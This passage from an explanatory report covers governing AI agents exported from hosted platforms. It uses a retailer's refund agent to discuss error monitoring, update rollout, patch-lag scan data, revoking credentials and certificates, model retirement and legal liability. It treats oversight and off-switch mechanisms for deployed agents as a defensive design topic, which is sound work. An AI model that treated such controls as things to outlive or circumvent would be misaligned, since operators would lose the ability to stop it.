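Automatically scoring every decision could be much faster, even with an imperfect scorer. The best scorer in the Verint study missed 37.5% of wrong answers. A scorer with that miss rate would find about 25 of the refund agent's errors a day at the 2% error rate and 62 or 63 at the 5% rate. The retailer would probably notice the difference within a day, as long as the scorer did not also mark many correct decisions as wrong.

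However, the scorer might be missing the same information as the copy. If the errors rose because the copy lost its list of exceptions, and the scorer didn't have the list either, the scorer would approve all the new mistakes and the daily count would stay at about 25. The retailer should get the scorer's documents from a separate source and keep the human review.

Random review is a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose that once in 10,000 requests the copy sends a refund to a card that didn't pay for the order. This would happen about every five days, but staff review only 40 decisions a day, so they would take about 250 days on average to see a case. The copy would have made about 50 such payments by then. Reviewing 10% of decisions would shorten the average wait to 50 days but take ten hours of staff time a day. The payment software could instead compare the two cards on every refund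 and block the first mismatch.

The retailer can't write rules for failures nobody has thought of. To look for those, staff can review a second sample of unusual cases, such as the largest refunds and the longest runs. They should count its errors separately from those in the random sample. Unusual cases probably contain more mistakes, so combining the two could set off the weekly alarm when the copy's overall error rate hasn't changed.

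## Keeping copies updated and withdrawing them

When staff correct a fault in a hosted agent, everyone who uses the agent gets the correction. A copy outside the platform keeps the fault until its operator learns of it, tests the new version and installs it. Suppose the retailer gives its refund agent to 40 franchise shops, each of which runs its own copy and handles 50 of the 2,000 daily requests. A fault in the instructions causes wrong decisions on 3% of requests, or 60 a day across all the shops. On the platform, a correction within a day would limit the total to about 60 wrong decisions. If half the shops install the correction after one week and the rest after four, the total is about 1,050.

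A few slow operators are enough to prolong a fault. Even if each of 40 shops has a 95% chance of installing the update by the deadline, the chance that all of them do is about 13%.

### Getting an update to every copy

The retailer first has to know where the copies are. It needs a register that lists each copy's identifier, operator and host, the versions of the agent, harness and model it runs, its credentials, and the people who receive warnings and can stop it. Some operators will forget to register a copy, so the retailer can compare the register with its payment records. A credential that was used to make refunds last month but isn't in the register probably belongs to an unlisted copy. This works only if every copy has its own credentials. Each copy can also report its version once a day. If a week passes without a report, someone has to find out whether the operator switched the copy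 off or disconnected it.

Warnings have to reach a person who can act on them. OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a model it plans to retire and publishes the shutdown date in a form that software can check. The email is of little use if it goes to a developer who built the agent and has since left, so an address that several people read is safer.

Security warnings can come from governments and non-profits. After researchers found flaws in n8n, a tool that companies can host themselves to automate work and run agents, the government-run Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published an alert, *Vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026). Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable systems, also alerts the owners of affected n8n servers.

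An operator may get more security warnings than it can read. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories, about six a day, between 31 January and 15 April 2026 for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers. Only 28 concerned the distribution of plugins and skills, so an operator that installs none could ignore those. But just over half concerned the gateway that connects the agent's parts or the channels through which it receives messages, and few operators could ignore those.

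Updates should be digitally signed, and the system running the copy should refuse any update without a valid signature. A valid signature shows that an update is genuine, but not that it works or is the latest version. An attacker could offer the copy an old version that is validly signed but has a known fault, so the system should also refuse any version older than the installed one unless an authorised person approves it.

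The deadline for installing an update should depend on how much each day's delay costs. If a fault causes 60 wrong refunds a day at an average of $40, a two-week deadline allows up to $33,600 in losses. Official deadlines can be much longer. For one n8n flaw, Intel 471's *CVE-2025-68613 Zerobot botnet exploits critical vulnerability impacting n8n AI orchestration platform* dates the advisory to 19 December 2025 and the first attacks to mid-January. US federal agencies had until 25 March to install the fix, about ten weeks after the attacks began.

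The operator may also have to act before a fix exists. The Stack's *Langflow instances are getting exploited again* (2026) reports that the maintainers of Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents, took six months to fix a flaw that the security firm Tenable reported in January. An operator that learns of an unfixed flaw can switch off the affected function or disconnect the copy from the internet. Censys (2026), a company that scans the internet, advised operators to restrict or disconnect exposed n8n servers until they had installed the fix.

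The operator also needs to be able to restore the previous version in case the update makes the copy worse. This means keeping the old code, instructions, documents and settings together, and practising the restoration before an emergency. Restoring the old version also brings back the fault that the update fixed, so it may be better to send the affected requests to staff. If the old version depends on a model that the provider has since shut down, restoring the files won't make the agent run.

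### How long operators take to install fixes

Internet scans are the best evidence of how quickly operators update self-hosted agent software. A scanner contacts many internet addresses and uses the replies to identify the software and, where possible, its version. Scans miss copies on private networks and don't show whether an agent began on a hosted platform.

The clearest figures come from Censys' *May 7 Advisory* (2025), published four weeks after researchers disclosed a critical flaw in Langflow. Censys found 1,156 Langflow servers and queried each for its version number. Of these, 360 (31%) were running a vulnerable version, 287 (25%) had the fix, and 509 did not return a version. The share without the fix was therefore between 31% and 75% of all the servers, and 56% of those that returned a version.

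Langflow users who installed version 1.3.0, the 2025 fix, had to update again the following year. runZero's *Latest Langflow vulnerability* advised users to install version 1.8.2 to fix a later flaw, and the flaw that Tenable reported required version 1.9.0.

n8n's developers released a fix for a critical flaw on 18 November 2025, but the flaw was not publicly disclosed until 7 January 2026, so operators who install only urgent updates had no public warning for seven weeks. Shortly after the disclosure, Shadowserver found that more than 105,000 of over 230,000 servers, about 46%, were vulnerable, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A hosting provider could have applied the fix for all its customers in November.

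Shadowserver's count for 11 January was 59,559, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue*. Cybersecurity Dive does not explain the fall, but operators may have updated or disconnected their servers, or Shadowserver may have improved its test. Around the same time, Censys searched for servers running versions older than the fix and found 26,512, less than half of Shadowserver's count.

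This makes longer trends hard to interpret. Underhill (2025), in *103K n8n Automation Instances at Risk From RCE Flaw*, reported more than 103,000 exposed servers on 23 December, four days after the advisory for another n8n flaw. SC Media (2026) credits Censys with a similar December figure and gives Shadowserver's count for 5 February as 24,607. In January, Shadowserver had found more vulnerable servers than Censys, so the change of scanner probably doesn't explain the whole fall, but the two counts are not enough to calculate a reliable rate of updating.

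OpenClaw's developers released fixes for several flaws on 29 January 2026. The security firm SecurityScorecard published a scan on 9 February, according to Penligent, a security vendor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed copies and considered 63% of them vulnerable. Most ran versions older than the January release, as Techzine also reported.

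Later estimates of the number of exposed OpenClaw systems differ. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* (2026) gives a range of 65,000 to 180,000, while *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, gives more than 500,000. *ASTELD* cites reports that about 15,000 of these systems were directly exploitable. That is 3%, compared with the 63% that SecurityScorecard called vulnerable, but the two studies counted different things, so the lower share doesn't show that operators became better at updating.

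A vulnerable version may also be less dangerous than it sounds. *The Ni8mare Test* reports that the security company Horizon3.ai examined its customers' n8n systems and found that the January flaw affected none of them in practice, even those running a vulnerable version. A security company's customers are probably more careful than most operators, so this result may not apply to others.

The retailer should still plan for many copies to remain out of date a month after a warning. An internet scan would not help it find a copy with an outdated returns policy, because the scan detects the software version, not the agent's instructions and documents.

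### Documented harm

None of these reports documents harm traced to an agent exported or cloned from a hosted platform. SecurityScorecard came closest when it linked 549 exposed OpenClaw systems to earlier breaches. However, the link does not show that OpenClaw caused them, and users normally install OpenClaw themselves rather than export an agent from a platform. The Stack reports that attackers exploited flaws in Langflow to break into its users' systems, but not whether any of the agents there were exported copies.

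The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that exported agents are safe. There is no general public register of copies, and a wrong refund looks the same whether the original agent or a copy issued it. Investigators who find a compromised server may also have no reason to ask where its agent was built.

### What can still stop a copy

An administrator who can no longer use the platform's off switch may still be able to stop a copy from outside. The options depend on which services the copy needs.

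| Action | Who can take it | When it works | What the copy may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| End access to the model | The model's provider | After a code export, but not after full self-hosting | Run its other code or switch to another model |
| Cancel credentials | The organisation that issued them | After either kind of export | Tell customers that refunds are coming |
| Refuse the agent's requests | Each service that it calls | When the service can recognise the copy | Use services that accept it |
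| Withdraw the certificate | The certificate's issuer | When others check the certificate and act on the result | Carry on as before if nobody checks |

Refusing requests can be more precise than cancelling credentials. If version 14 of the refund agent has a fault, the payment software could reject refunds from version 14 and still accept those from version 15. But the software needs a reliable way to identify the version, because the version a copy reports may be wrong.

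### When the provider withdraws the model

A provider has some power over a code export because it can retire the model the export calls. After the shutdown date, the provider's service refuses requests for that model from every copy, including forgotten ones. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants. It may retire preview models with much less notice, such as two weeks, and it can retire any model sooner for safety or compliance reasons.

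OpenAI gave six months' notice of GPT-5's shutdown, from 11 June to 11 December 2026, but only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. It does not explain the difference on its retirement page. If the refund agent used GPT-4.1, the retailer would have three months to test a replacement and ask its auditor whether the certificate still applied. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown, but an operator shouldn't assume it will qualify.

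A copy may keep running after its model is shut down, because developers sometimes write code that switches to another model if the first one is unavailable. This avoids an interruption in service but may leave an untested agent handling refunds. The retailer should check for this code before the shutdown date and decide whether to remove it.

The provider can also cut off a company that stands between it and the operator. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract that supplied OpenAI's models to Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX had just bought. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. It proposed a cutoff on 12 November, giving the longest notice the contract provided,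 and said it would not supply future models in the meantime.

The cutoff would have affected unattended agents more than people working in the editor. *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reported that users could connect their own OpenAI accounts for chat and agent requests, but not for cloud agents or automations. An operator with a similar arrangement should therefore check which functions would work with its own account and which depend on the intermediary's contract.

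Cursor kept its access. OpenAI extended the arrangement on the day of the planned cutoff without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, and OpenAI announced a new agreement on 2 December. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms. The episode is good evidence that a provider can threaten to withdraw a model for contractual reasons, but it provides little evidence of how well a withdrawal would work in an emergency, because OpenAI never carried out the threat.

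A provider cannot update or withdraw downloaded weights, as OpenAI acknowledged in the model card for its gpt-oss models. The old weights will keep running even after the company publishes a better version. To stop a fully self-hosted refund agent, the retailer would have to rely on its own off switch, the payment company and the other services the copy uses. The operator does benefit in one way, since nobody can retire the model and prevent a return to an earlier version.

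### How quickly a withdrawal takes effect

Revocation means withdrawing a certificate or credential before it expires. A service that relies on the document can learn of this in several ways.

With a revocation list, the issuer publishes the serial numbers of the certificates it has withdrawn, and each service downloads the list regularly. With an online status check, the service checks the agent's certificate with the issuer when the agent makes a request. Short-lived credentials expire after a few hours or days unless the issuer renews them, so the issuer can withdraw one by not renewing it.

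Suppose the auditor withdraws the refund agent's certificate nine months before it expires. The table shows how long the copy could keep making refunds for each method the payment company might use.

| Method | Longest delay | Requests in that time | If the connection to the issuer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the end date on the certificate | Nine months | About 540,000 | Nothing changes |
| Download a revocation list every day | One day | Up to 2,000 | The payment company uses its old list or stops accepting the agent |
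| Check the status before each payment | Usually seconds | Very few | The payment company must refuse the payment or accept it without a check |
| Require a credential that the issuer renews daily | One day | Up to 2,000 | The credential expires, even if the copy is working properly |

If the copy had a 5% error rate, it could make about 27,000 wrong decisions before the certificate's printed end date, compared with 100 in the day before a short-lived credential expired.

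These times assume that the issuer of the credential knows about the withdrawal. If the issuer's software renews every credential automatically, the daily expiry does not stop the copy, so the software should check the certificate before each renewal. If it checks against a list that it downloads once a day, the delay in updating the list and the delay before the credential expires can add up to almost two days.

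A shorter credential lifetime limits the damage but makes outages more disruptive. With a one-hour credential, the copy could handle only about 83 more requests after a withdrawal, but an hour-long failure of the renewal service could stop a healthy agent. If the retailer instead renewed a 24-hour credential every 12 hours, it would have at least 12 hours to repair the renewal service, and a withdrawal would still take effect within a day.

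None of these methods can reach a copy that is completely offline. A fully self-hosted copy could keep reading files, writing replies and changing records on the computer it runs on. Another system on the same private network could still refuse the copy's expired credential, because checking the date requires only a correct clock. A revocation list would be less useful there, because the last version downloaded would not include later withdrawals.

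An offline agent might also queue its refunds and send them when the connection returns. The payment system should check the credential when it receives them, even if the credential was valid when the agent made the decision.

Companies are beginning to sell these controls for agents. DigiCert's *AI Agent Trust*, a datasheet for a product in preview, describes short-lived credentials and a revocable "passport" that lists the systems an agent may use, the actions it may take and its accountable owner. A proxy, a program between the agent and other services, checks the passport and allows or blocks each action. The product can also check the agent's platform before issuing a credential. This could prevent a clone on an unapproved server from getting one, but the datasheet reports no tests. The services would also have to reject agents that bypass the proxy.

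### A certificate that others would have to enforce

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate that would license one deployment of an AI system, including the model, its data, the actions it can take, the role of human supervisors, its shutdown controls and its intended use. An exported refund agent that had lost its off switch would therefore count as a different deployment, even if its code were the same.

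An assessor would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with its intended purpose, effects on third parties, human control and ease of auditing. In high-risk uses, every score would have to reach a set threshold. If the threshold were 70, a deployment with scores of 85, 80, 90, 55 and 75 would fail because of the 55 for human control, although its average is 77. The risk scale would have to be reversed before anyone could use this scoring, because Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm but requires a high score to pass.

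The certificate would have an expiry date. The issuer could suspend or revoke it after a serious incident, a change outside the approved scope or the discovery of false evidence, or if a regulator raised the thresholds. The issuer would record the revocation in a public log designed to expose later tampering, and other organisations' software could check the certificate's current status.

For the refund agent, somebody would have to detect the wrong payments and report them to the issuer. The issuer would have to investigate and record the revocation, and the payment company would have to check the record before the next refund and refuse to pay. The certificate itself cannot detect drift or stop a running program, although Saparning writes that a system that drifts out of compliance "automatically becomes legally and economically non-operational".

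Insurers are central to the plan because they would cover an AI system only while its certificate was valid, giving operators a financial reason to stop using a system whose certificate had been revoked. Regulators would have to write the requirement into law, and operators of infrastructure such as hospitals and ports would have to check certificates before allowing a system to run. Saparning suggests starting with insurers and critical infrastructure in 2026 and 2027, but the paper reports no trial and names no organisation that has agreed to take part.

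Insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators could each end an authorisation. This could help if one of them were slow to act, but one insurer's mistake could also leave the retailer without its refund agent. The scheme would therefore need a way to settle disagreements quickly. It would also need the retailer's payment processor to check the certificate. Otherwise, the copy could continue sending refunds after the insurer had cancelled its cover.

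## Settling who is responsible after the export

If a copy keeps sending refunds after its insurer has cancelled its cover, someone else has to bear the loss. The operator can work out who more easily by splitting "who is responsible?" into four questions: who must prevent harm, who must watch for it, who must report it and who must pay for it. The answers may differ. When one of the retailer's 40 franchise shops runs a copy of the refund agent, the retailer writes the corrections, but the shop may be the only one that can see the agent's daily decisions. Either may have to report an accident, and a court could order both to compensate an injured customer.

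The table shows what each party can do about a shop's copy after a code export.

| Party | What it can do about the copy | What it usually cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Fix, restrict or retire the hosted model | Tell whether a refund was right |
| Origin platform | Hand over old traces and tests, if it still has them | Monitor or stop the copy |
| Certifier | Confirm what it examined and withdraw the certificate | Notice a fault in a copy it has not tested |
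| The agent's maker (the retailer) | Write corrections and warn operators | Install a correction on a shop's system |
| Operator (the shop) | Test, monitor, update and stop the copy | Change the hosted model |
| Whoever made an unauthorised clone | Disclose what they changed and who received it | Rely on the original's certificate |

It makes sense to give each job to the party that can do it, but the law doesn't always do this, especially in deciding who pays.

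### When the EU AI Act applies

Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, most of the duties relevant to an export apply to providers and deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider is, roughly, an organisation that develops a system and supplies it or starts using it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work. An agent that handles ordinary shop refunds is very unlikely to be high-risk, so these duties would not normally apply. They would apply if the retailer's personnel department reused the exported agent to rank job applicants.

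*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a similar case in which a company builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose AI system. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even if the underlying technology is the same. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Microsoft and Apple, though he alone is responsible for its conclusions.

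The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law of 8 July 2026, gave companies more time to prepare for the AI Act's high-risk rules. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

Article 25 determines when somebody else takes over the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the July amendments, lists three ways in which a deployer, distributor or other third party can become the provider:

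- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use (a contract can allocate the duties differently).
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must still help the new provider. The July amendments specify that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An operator that wants to use an exported agent for recruitment should look for a statement like this in the platform's terms. Otherwise it could take on all the provider's duties with no right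 to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its assessed purpose. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment even if the same organisation continues to use it.

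An export might meet this definition. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the explanatory text before the Act's binding rules, gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. Exporting a hiring agent as code would replace the harness and remove the platform's monitoring, so the retailer would find it hard to argue that nothing relevant had changed. A transfer to another account on the same platform probably wouldn't count by itself, and a code export that the provider had planned and assessed from the start probably wouldn't either.

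Schnurr points out that a provider can therefore either assess a wide range of future changes at the start, which costs more, or assess only the present system and leave its customers to deal with reassessment later.

The boundary is less clear for small changes. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer uses a high-risk system to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer might then extend the system to every job it advertises, retrain it on the latest 12 months of applications, or lower the score that applicants need to reach the shortlist. Any of these changes could affect who gets an interview, even lowering the score, which doesn't alter any code. Schnurr does not treat any of them as clearly substantial.

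A system can also become riskier even if nobody modifies it. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses one AI system to estimate patients' surgical risk and another to warn staff if a patient deteriorates after the operation. The warning system uses the first system's risk scores. When the first system's provider updates it, the scores shift, and the warning system may become less reliable although its own software is unchanged. An operator that connects an exported agent to other systems should therefore ask for notice of changes to those systems too.

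The Act also puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, and somebody who retrains a downloaded model might become one. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an article by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Act does not settle who is responsible after somebody modifies such a model. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that the modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the retraining uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Very few operators of exported agents would come close to that.

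### Who watches and reports under the Act

Article 72 makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for monitoring it after sale. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and deployers may supply that data. After a full self-hosting export, the operator may be the provider's only source, so the provider needs an agreement that requires the operator to send the data.

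Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor how the system operates and assign competent people to oversee it. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also keep any system logs under its control for at least six months. On a hosted platform, the provider may hold most of those logs. After an export, the operator holds them, but they exist only if it switched on recording.

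After a serious incident, the deployer must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider normally has 15 days to report it to the authorities, 10 if somebody has died, and two if the incident is widespread or severe, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company. If the deployer can't reach the provider, perhaps because the agent's maker has closed down, the deployer must follow the provider's reporting rules itself. A retailer that built its own hiring agent and runs it has the duties of both provider and deployer.

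Schnurr also identifies a gap in the rules. An agent with access to many of a company's systems might start doing high-risk work, such as comparing job candidates, without anyone choosing to use it for that. Article 25 gives the provider's duties to whoever changes the agent's purpose, and here it is hard to say who did. The operator can reduce this risk by limiting the agent's permissions, since an agent that can't open personnel files is much less likely to start ranking applicants.

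Using open-source software would not avoid these duties, because the Act exempts many open-source AI systems but not high-risk ones (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### Paying for injury and damage in the EU

The AI Act does not determine who pays compensation. For physical harm in the EU, a victim may be able to claim under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until the same date to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Victims have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that anybody was careless.

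Under the text published by Lexaris, software is a product whether customers download it or use it online, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. An agent is therefore a product before and after export. The definition of a manufacturer quoted by DataGuidance also covers anyone who develops a product for their own use, or who presents themselves as its manufacturer by putting their name or trademark on it. A franchise shop that rebranded its copy of the refund agent as its own product could thus become liable as a manufacturer without changing any code.

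The directive would rarely help with a wrong refund decision. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss. If the agent wrongly denies a customer an $80 refund, the customer would have to rely on contract or consumer law. The directive becomes relevant if, for example, the agent tells a customer to test a faulty heater by plugging it in again, and the heater sets fire to the kitchen. Even then, lawyers might dispute whether the advice was a software defect or merely information, which the directive does not treat as a product.

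A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It can't use this defence if the defect was due to software, a related service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, provided that the cause was within its control. A manufacturer has control if it makes a change itself, agrees to someone else's change or can supply updates. The retailer therefore takes on more responsibility if it keeps the ability to update the shops' copies.

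Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer. The law treats the modified product as newly released. An agent from 2025 could therefore come under the new directive if an operator substantially modified it in 2027.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who wrote a free guardrail would not be liable for a defect in it, but a company that built the guardrail into a commercial agent could be. It is less clear how the exclusion applies to a company that gives away model weights to attract customers to its paid services.

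Product Law Perspective (2026) explains that companies cannot use a contract to limit or exclude their liability to the victim. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them. Suppose a fire causes $200,000 of damage, and the retailer's contract makes the shop responsible for 70% of any compensation. The customer can still claim all $200,000 from the retailer, which then has to recover $140,000 from the shop. If the shop is bankrupt, the retailer will probably have to bear most of that $140,000 too.

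### Support duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to deal with security flaws after sale. They must normally provide free security updates for at least five years, unless customers are likely to use the product for less time. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

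The Act covers software supplied on the EU market, but generally not services that customers only use online. The retailer may therefore take on new support duties when it replaces the shops' hosted agent with copies they install themselves. These duties concern security, so the contract would still have to specify who fixes an agent that misreads a returns policy.

### California's new audit laws

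California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither has a rule for systems changed or moved after an audit.

SB 813 requires a state agency to create, by 1 January 2028, a process for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", but it does not require companies to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

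Earlier drafts would have given certificates much more legal weight. The March 2025 version provided immunity for harm caused by certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later draft replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to disprove. Both protections applied only if the AI was certified at the time of the injury, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. A lawsuit over an exported agent might therefore have depended on whether an outdated certificate still counted. Legislators dropped both provisions, so a court can consider how much an audit of the original agent reveals about the exported copy.

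Under AB 1405, AI auditors must register with the state from 1 January 2029 if they audit the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists what their reports must include, such as the audit's scope, its results and anything the auditor could not examine. The auditor must sign and date a statement that the audit followed the law, and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. A voluntary audit of a refund agent would probably fall outside AB 1405. Where the law does apply, an operator could compare the exported copy with the scope stated in the report.

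### Contract, negligence and platform terms

Ordinary contract and negligence law will decide who pays for most of a refund agent's mistakes. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves national rules on contract and fault in place, and the two California laws do not replace contract or negligence law either. A contract claim depends on what the parties promised each other. In a negligence claim, the victim generally must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused their loss. Many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a business that loses money through an exported agent will often have to rely on its contract.

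Customers will usually claim against the company that served them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable after its website chatbot wrongly told a passenger he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind courts, but a company should not expect to avoid a claim by blaming its agent.

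Suppliers tend to make the operator responsible for checking an agent. GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, lets customers connect their own models to its agent platform. GitLab's *Agentic AI, enterprise control* (2026) states, "You own compatibility, performance, and risk evaluation for the models you bring." OpenAI's guidance on code exported from Agent Builder also leaves testing to the customer.

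These statements come from a blog post and a technical guide, so they are better evidence of who has to do the testing than of who would pay for a loss. The contract is more likely to settle who pays, and it often caps the supplier's liability. If the retailer pays a supplier $3,000 a month and the cap is one year's fees, the cap is $36,000. Sixty wrong refunds a day, at $40 each, would reach it in 15 days.

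### The certifier's position

The best-known European case on a certifier's liability concerns breast implants. Elisabeth Schmitt had French-made implants fitted in Germany in 2008. Two years later, French authorities found that the manufacturer had used industrial silicone, and she had the implants removed. The manufacturer became insolvent, so Schmitt claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, the company that had audited its quality system for EU certification. She argued that TÜV could have discovered the problem by inspecting delivery notes and invoices.

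The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a certifier in TÜV's position had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the implants or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations, including deciding whether the certification could continue. The court also found that the certifier's role was to protect patients, but left national law to determine when patients could claim compensation from it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017, whereas a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021 in a case brought by other women.

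TÜV had a formal role under EU medical-device law, so the case is only a rough guide for a private AI certifier. A company such as AIUC mainly has duties to the customer that hired it, under a contract that may limit its liability. A franchise shop with a copy of the agent may have no contract with the certifier. The shop's claim would be weaker if the certificate covered version 14 on the old platform and the shop was running version 15 on its own server.

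An operator that finds a serious fault should tell the certifier in writing. The certifier then has evidence to act on, cannot later claim it had no warning, and can check whether other certified agents have the same fault.

### A flaw present at certification

Suppose the retailer built the refund agent and supplied it as a code export to a franchise shop in the EU in 2027. The shop's copy tells a customer to check a faulty heater by plugging it in again, and the resulting fire causes $200,000 of damage to the customer's home. The heater's manufacturer may also be liable, but the cases here deal only with the agent. Courts have had little time to interpret the new directive, so the answers are only probable.

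In the first version of this case, the retailer's instructions have always contained the dangerous advice. The auditor certified the agent without noticing, because the tests didn't include any electrical goods.

The retailer was best placed to prevent the fire, since it wrote the instructions, and the shop should have been watching what its copy told customers. When the shop learns of the fire, it should tell the retailer, which can warn the other 39 shops and the certifier. The retailer will very likely have to pay despite the certificate, because the defect existed when it supplied the agent. The certifier will probably not have to pay unless it broke its contract or ignored a warning about electrical goods. The customer might also have a negligence claim against the shop if the shop started using its copy without testing it.

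### A model the operator replaced

This time, the agent gives safe advice when it leaves the retailer. The shop then switches it to a cheaper model without running any tests, and the agent now tells the customer to plug the heater in.

The shop made the change and was the only party that could test it, so it had the main responsibility for preventing the fire. If the retailer had not foreseen the new model and the new model made the agent more dangerous, the switch is probably a substantial modification, and the shop would be liable as a manufacturer. It could still avoid paying if the dangerous advice came from a part of the agent that the switch did not affect, such as a safety leaflet from the retailer.

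The retailer will probably not have to pay if the change was outside its control. However, it could lose that defence if the export agreement allowed the shop to use "any suitable model", because a manufacturer's consent to a change can bring that change within its control. The retailer would be safer naming the approved models and requiring the shop to repeat a set of safety tests before switching.

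The answer is different if the provider changes the hosted model without changing its name. The shop has not modified anything, and the model provider could be liable for a defective component. The shop might still be negligent if it received notice of the change under its contract and ignored it.

### An update the operator did not install

Suppose now that the retailer sends the shop a correction on 1 March, the shop does not install it, and the fire happens on 1 April.

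If the dangerous advice was in the agent from the start, the retailer is still liable to the customer, because offering a correction later does not undo a defect in the product it supplied. The retailer can try to recover some or all of what it pays the customer from the shop. The retailer has a better defence if the danger is new, for example if the heater's manufacturer first announced the fire risk in February. The directive's recitals give an owner's failure to install a safety update as an example of something beyond the manufacturer's control.

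That defence would be weaker if the retailer could have installed the update remotely, or if it emailed the warning to a developer who had left the shop a year earlier. The retailer needs to prove when it sent the warning, who received it and how clearly it described the danger, because the shop would not know from a notice that "version 15 improves stability" that the update was urgent.

The shop may also lose money through less serious errors. If the update also corrected a fault that caused wrong refunds on 3% of the shop's 50 daily requests, the delay until 1 April would lead to about 47 wrong refunds, costing the shop nearly $1,900 at $40 each. The shop would have little chance of recovering this money from a retailer that had already offered the correction.

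### A clone that shows the original's badge

In the last case, a former contractor copies the agent without permission, removes a safety instruction and sells the clone to another shop. The clone still carries the retailer's name and the certification badge.

The contractor supplied the defective clone and should have to pay, but may be hard to find or have no money. The retailer can defend itself by showing that it never put the clone on the market, which will be easier if it has an accurate register of its copies. The certifier has a good defence too, since it never examined the clone. Once the retailer and the certifier learn of the clone, both should warn the shop and ask the payment company to refuse the clone's requests.

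The customer may therefore have to claim against the shop that bought the clone. The shop could have asked the certifier whether the badge was genuine. The shop may also face a penalty even if nobody is hurt, because EU consumer law prohibits businesses from displaying a quality mark to consumers without the necessary authorisation. An authorised operator could break the same rule by leaving the badge on its copy after the issuer tells it to take the badge down.

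If the agent were high-risk, Article 25's rule on names would not fit well, because it covers someone who puts their own name on a system, and the contractor kept the retailer's name. The rule on substantial modification would probably apply, because the contractor removed a safety instruction.

### The export agreement

The retailer and the shop can avoid many of these disputes by signing an agreement before the copy handles its first request. The table lists suggested terms.

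| Clause | What the parties need to settle | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
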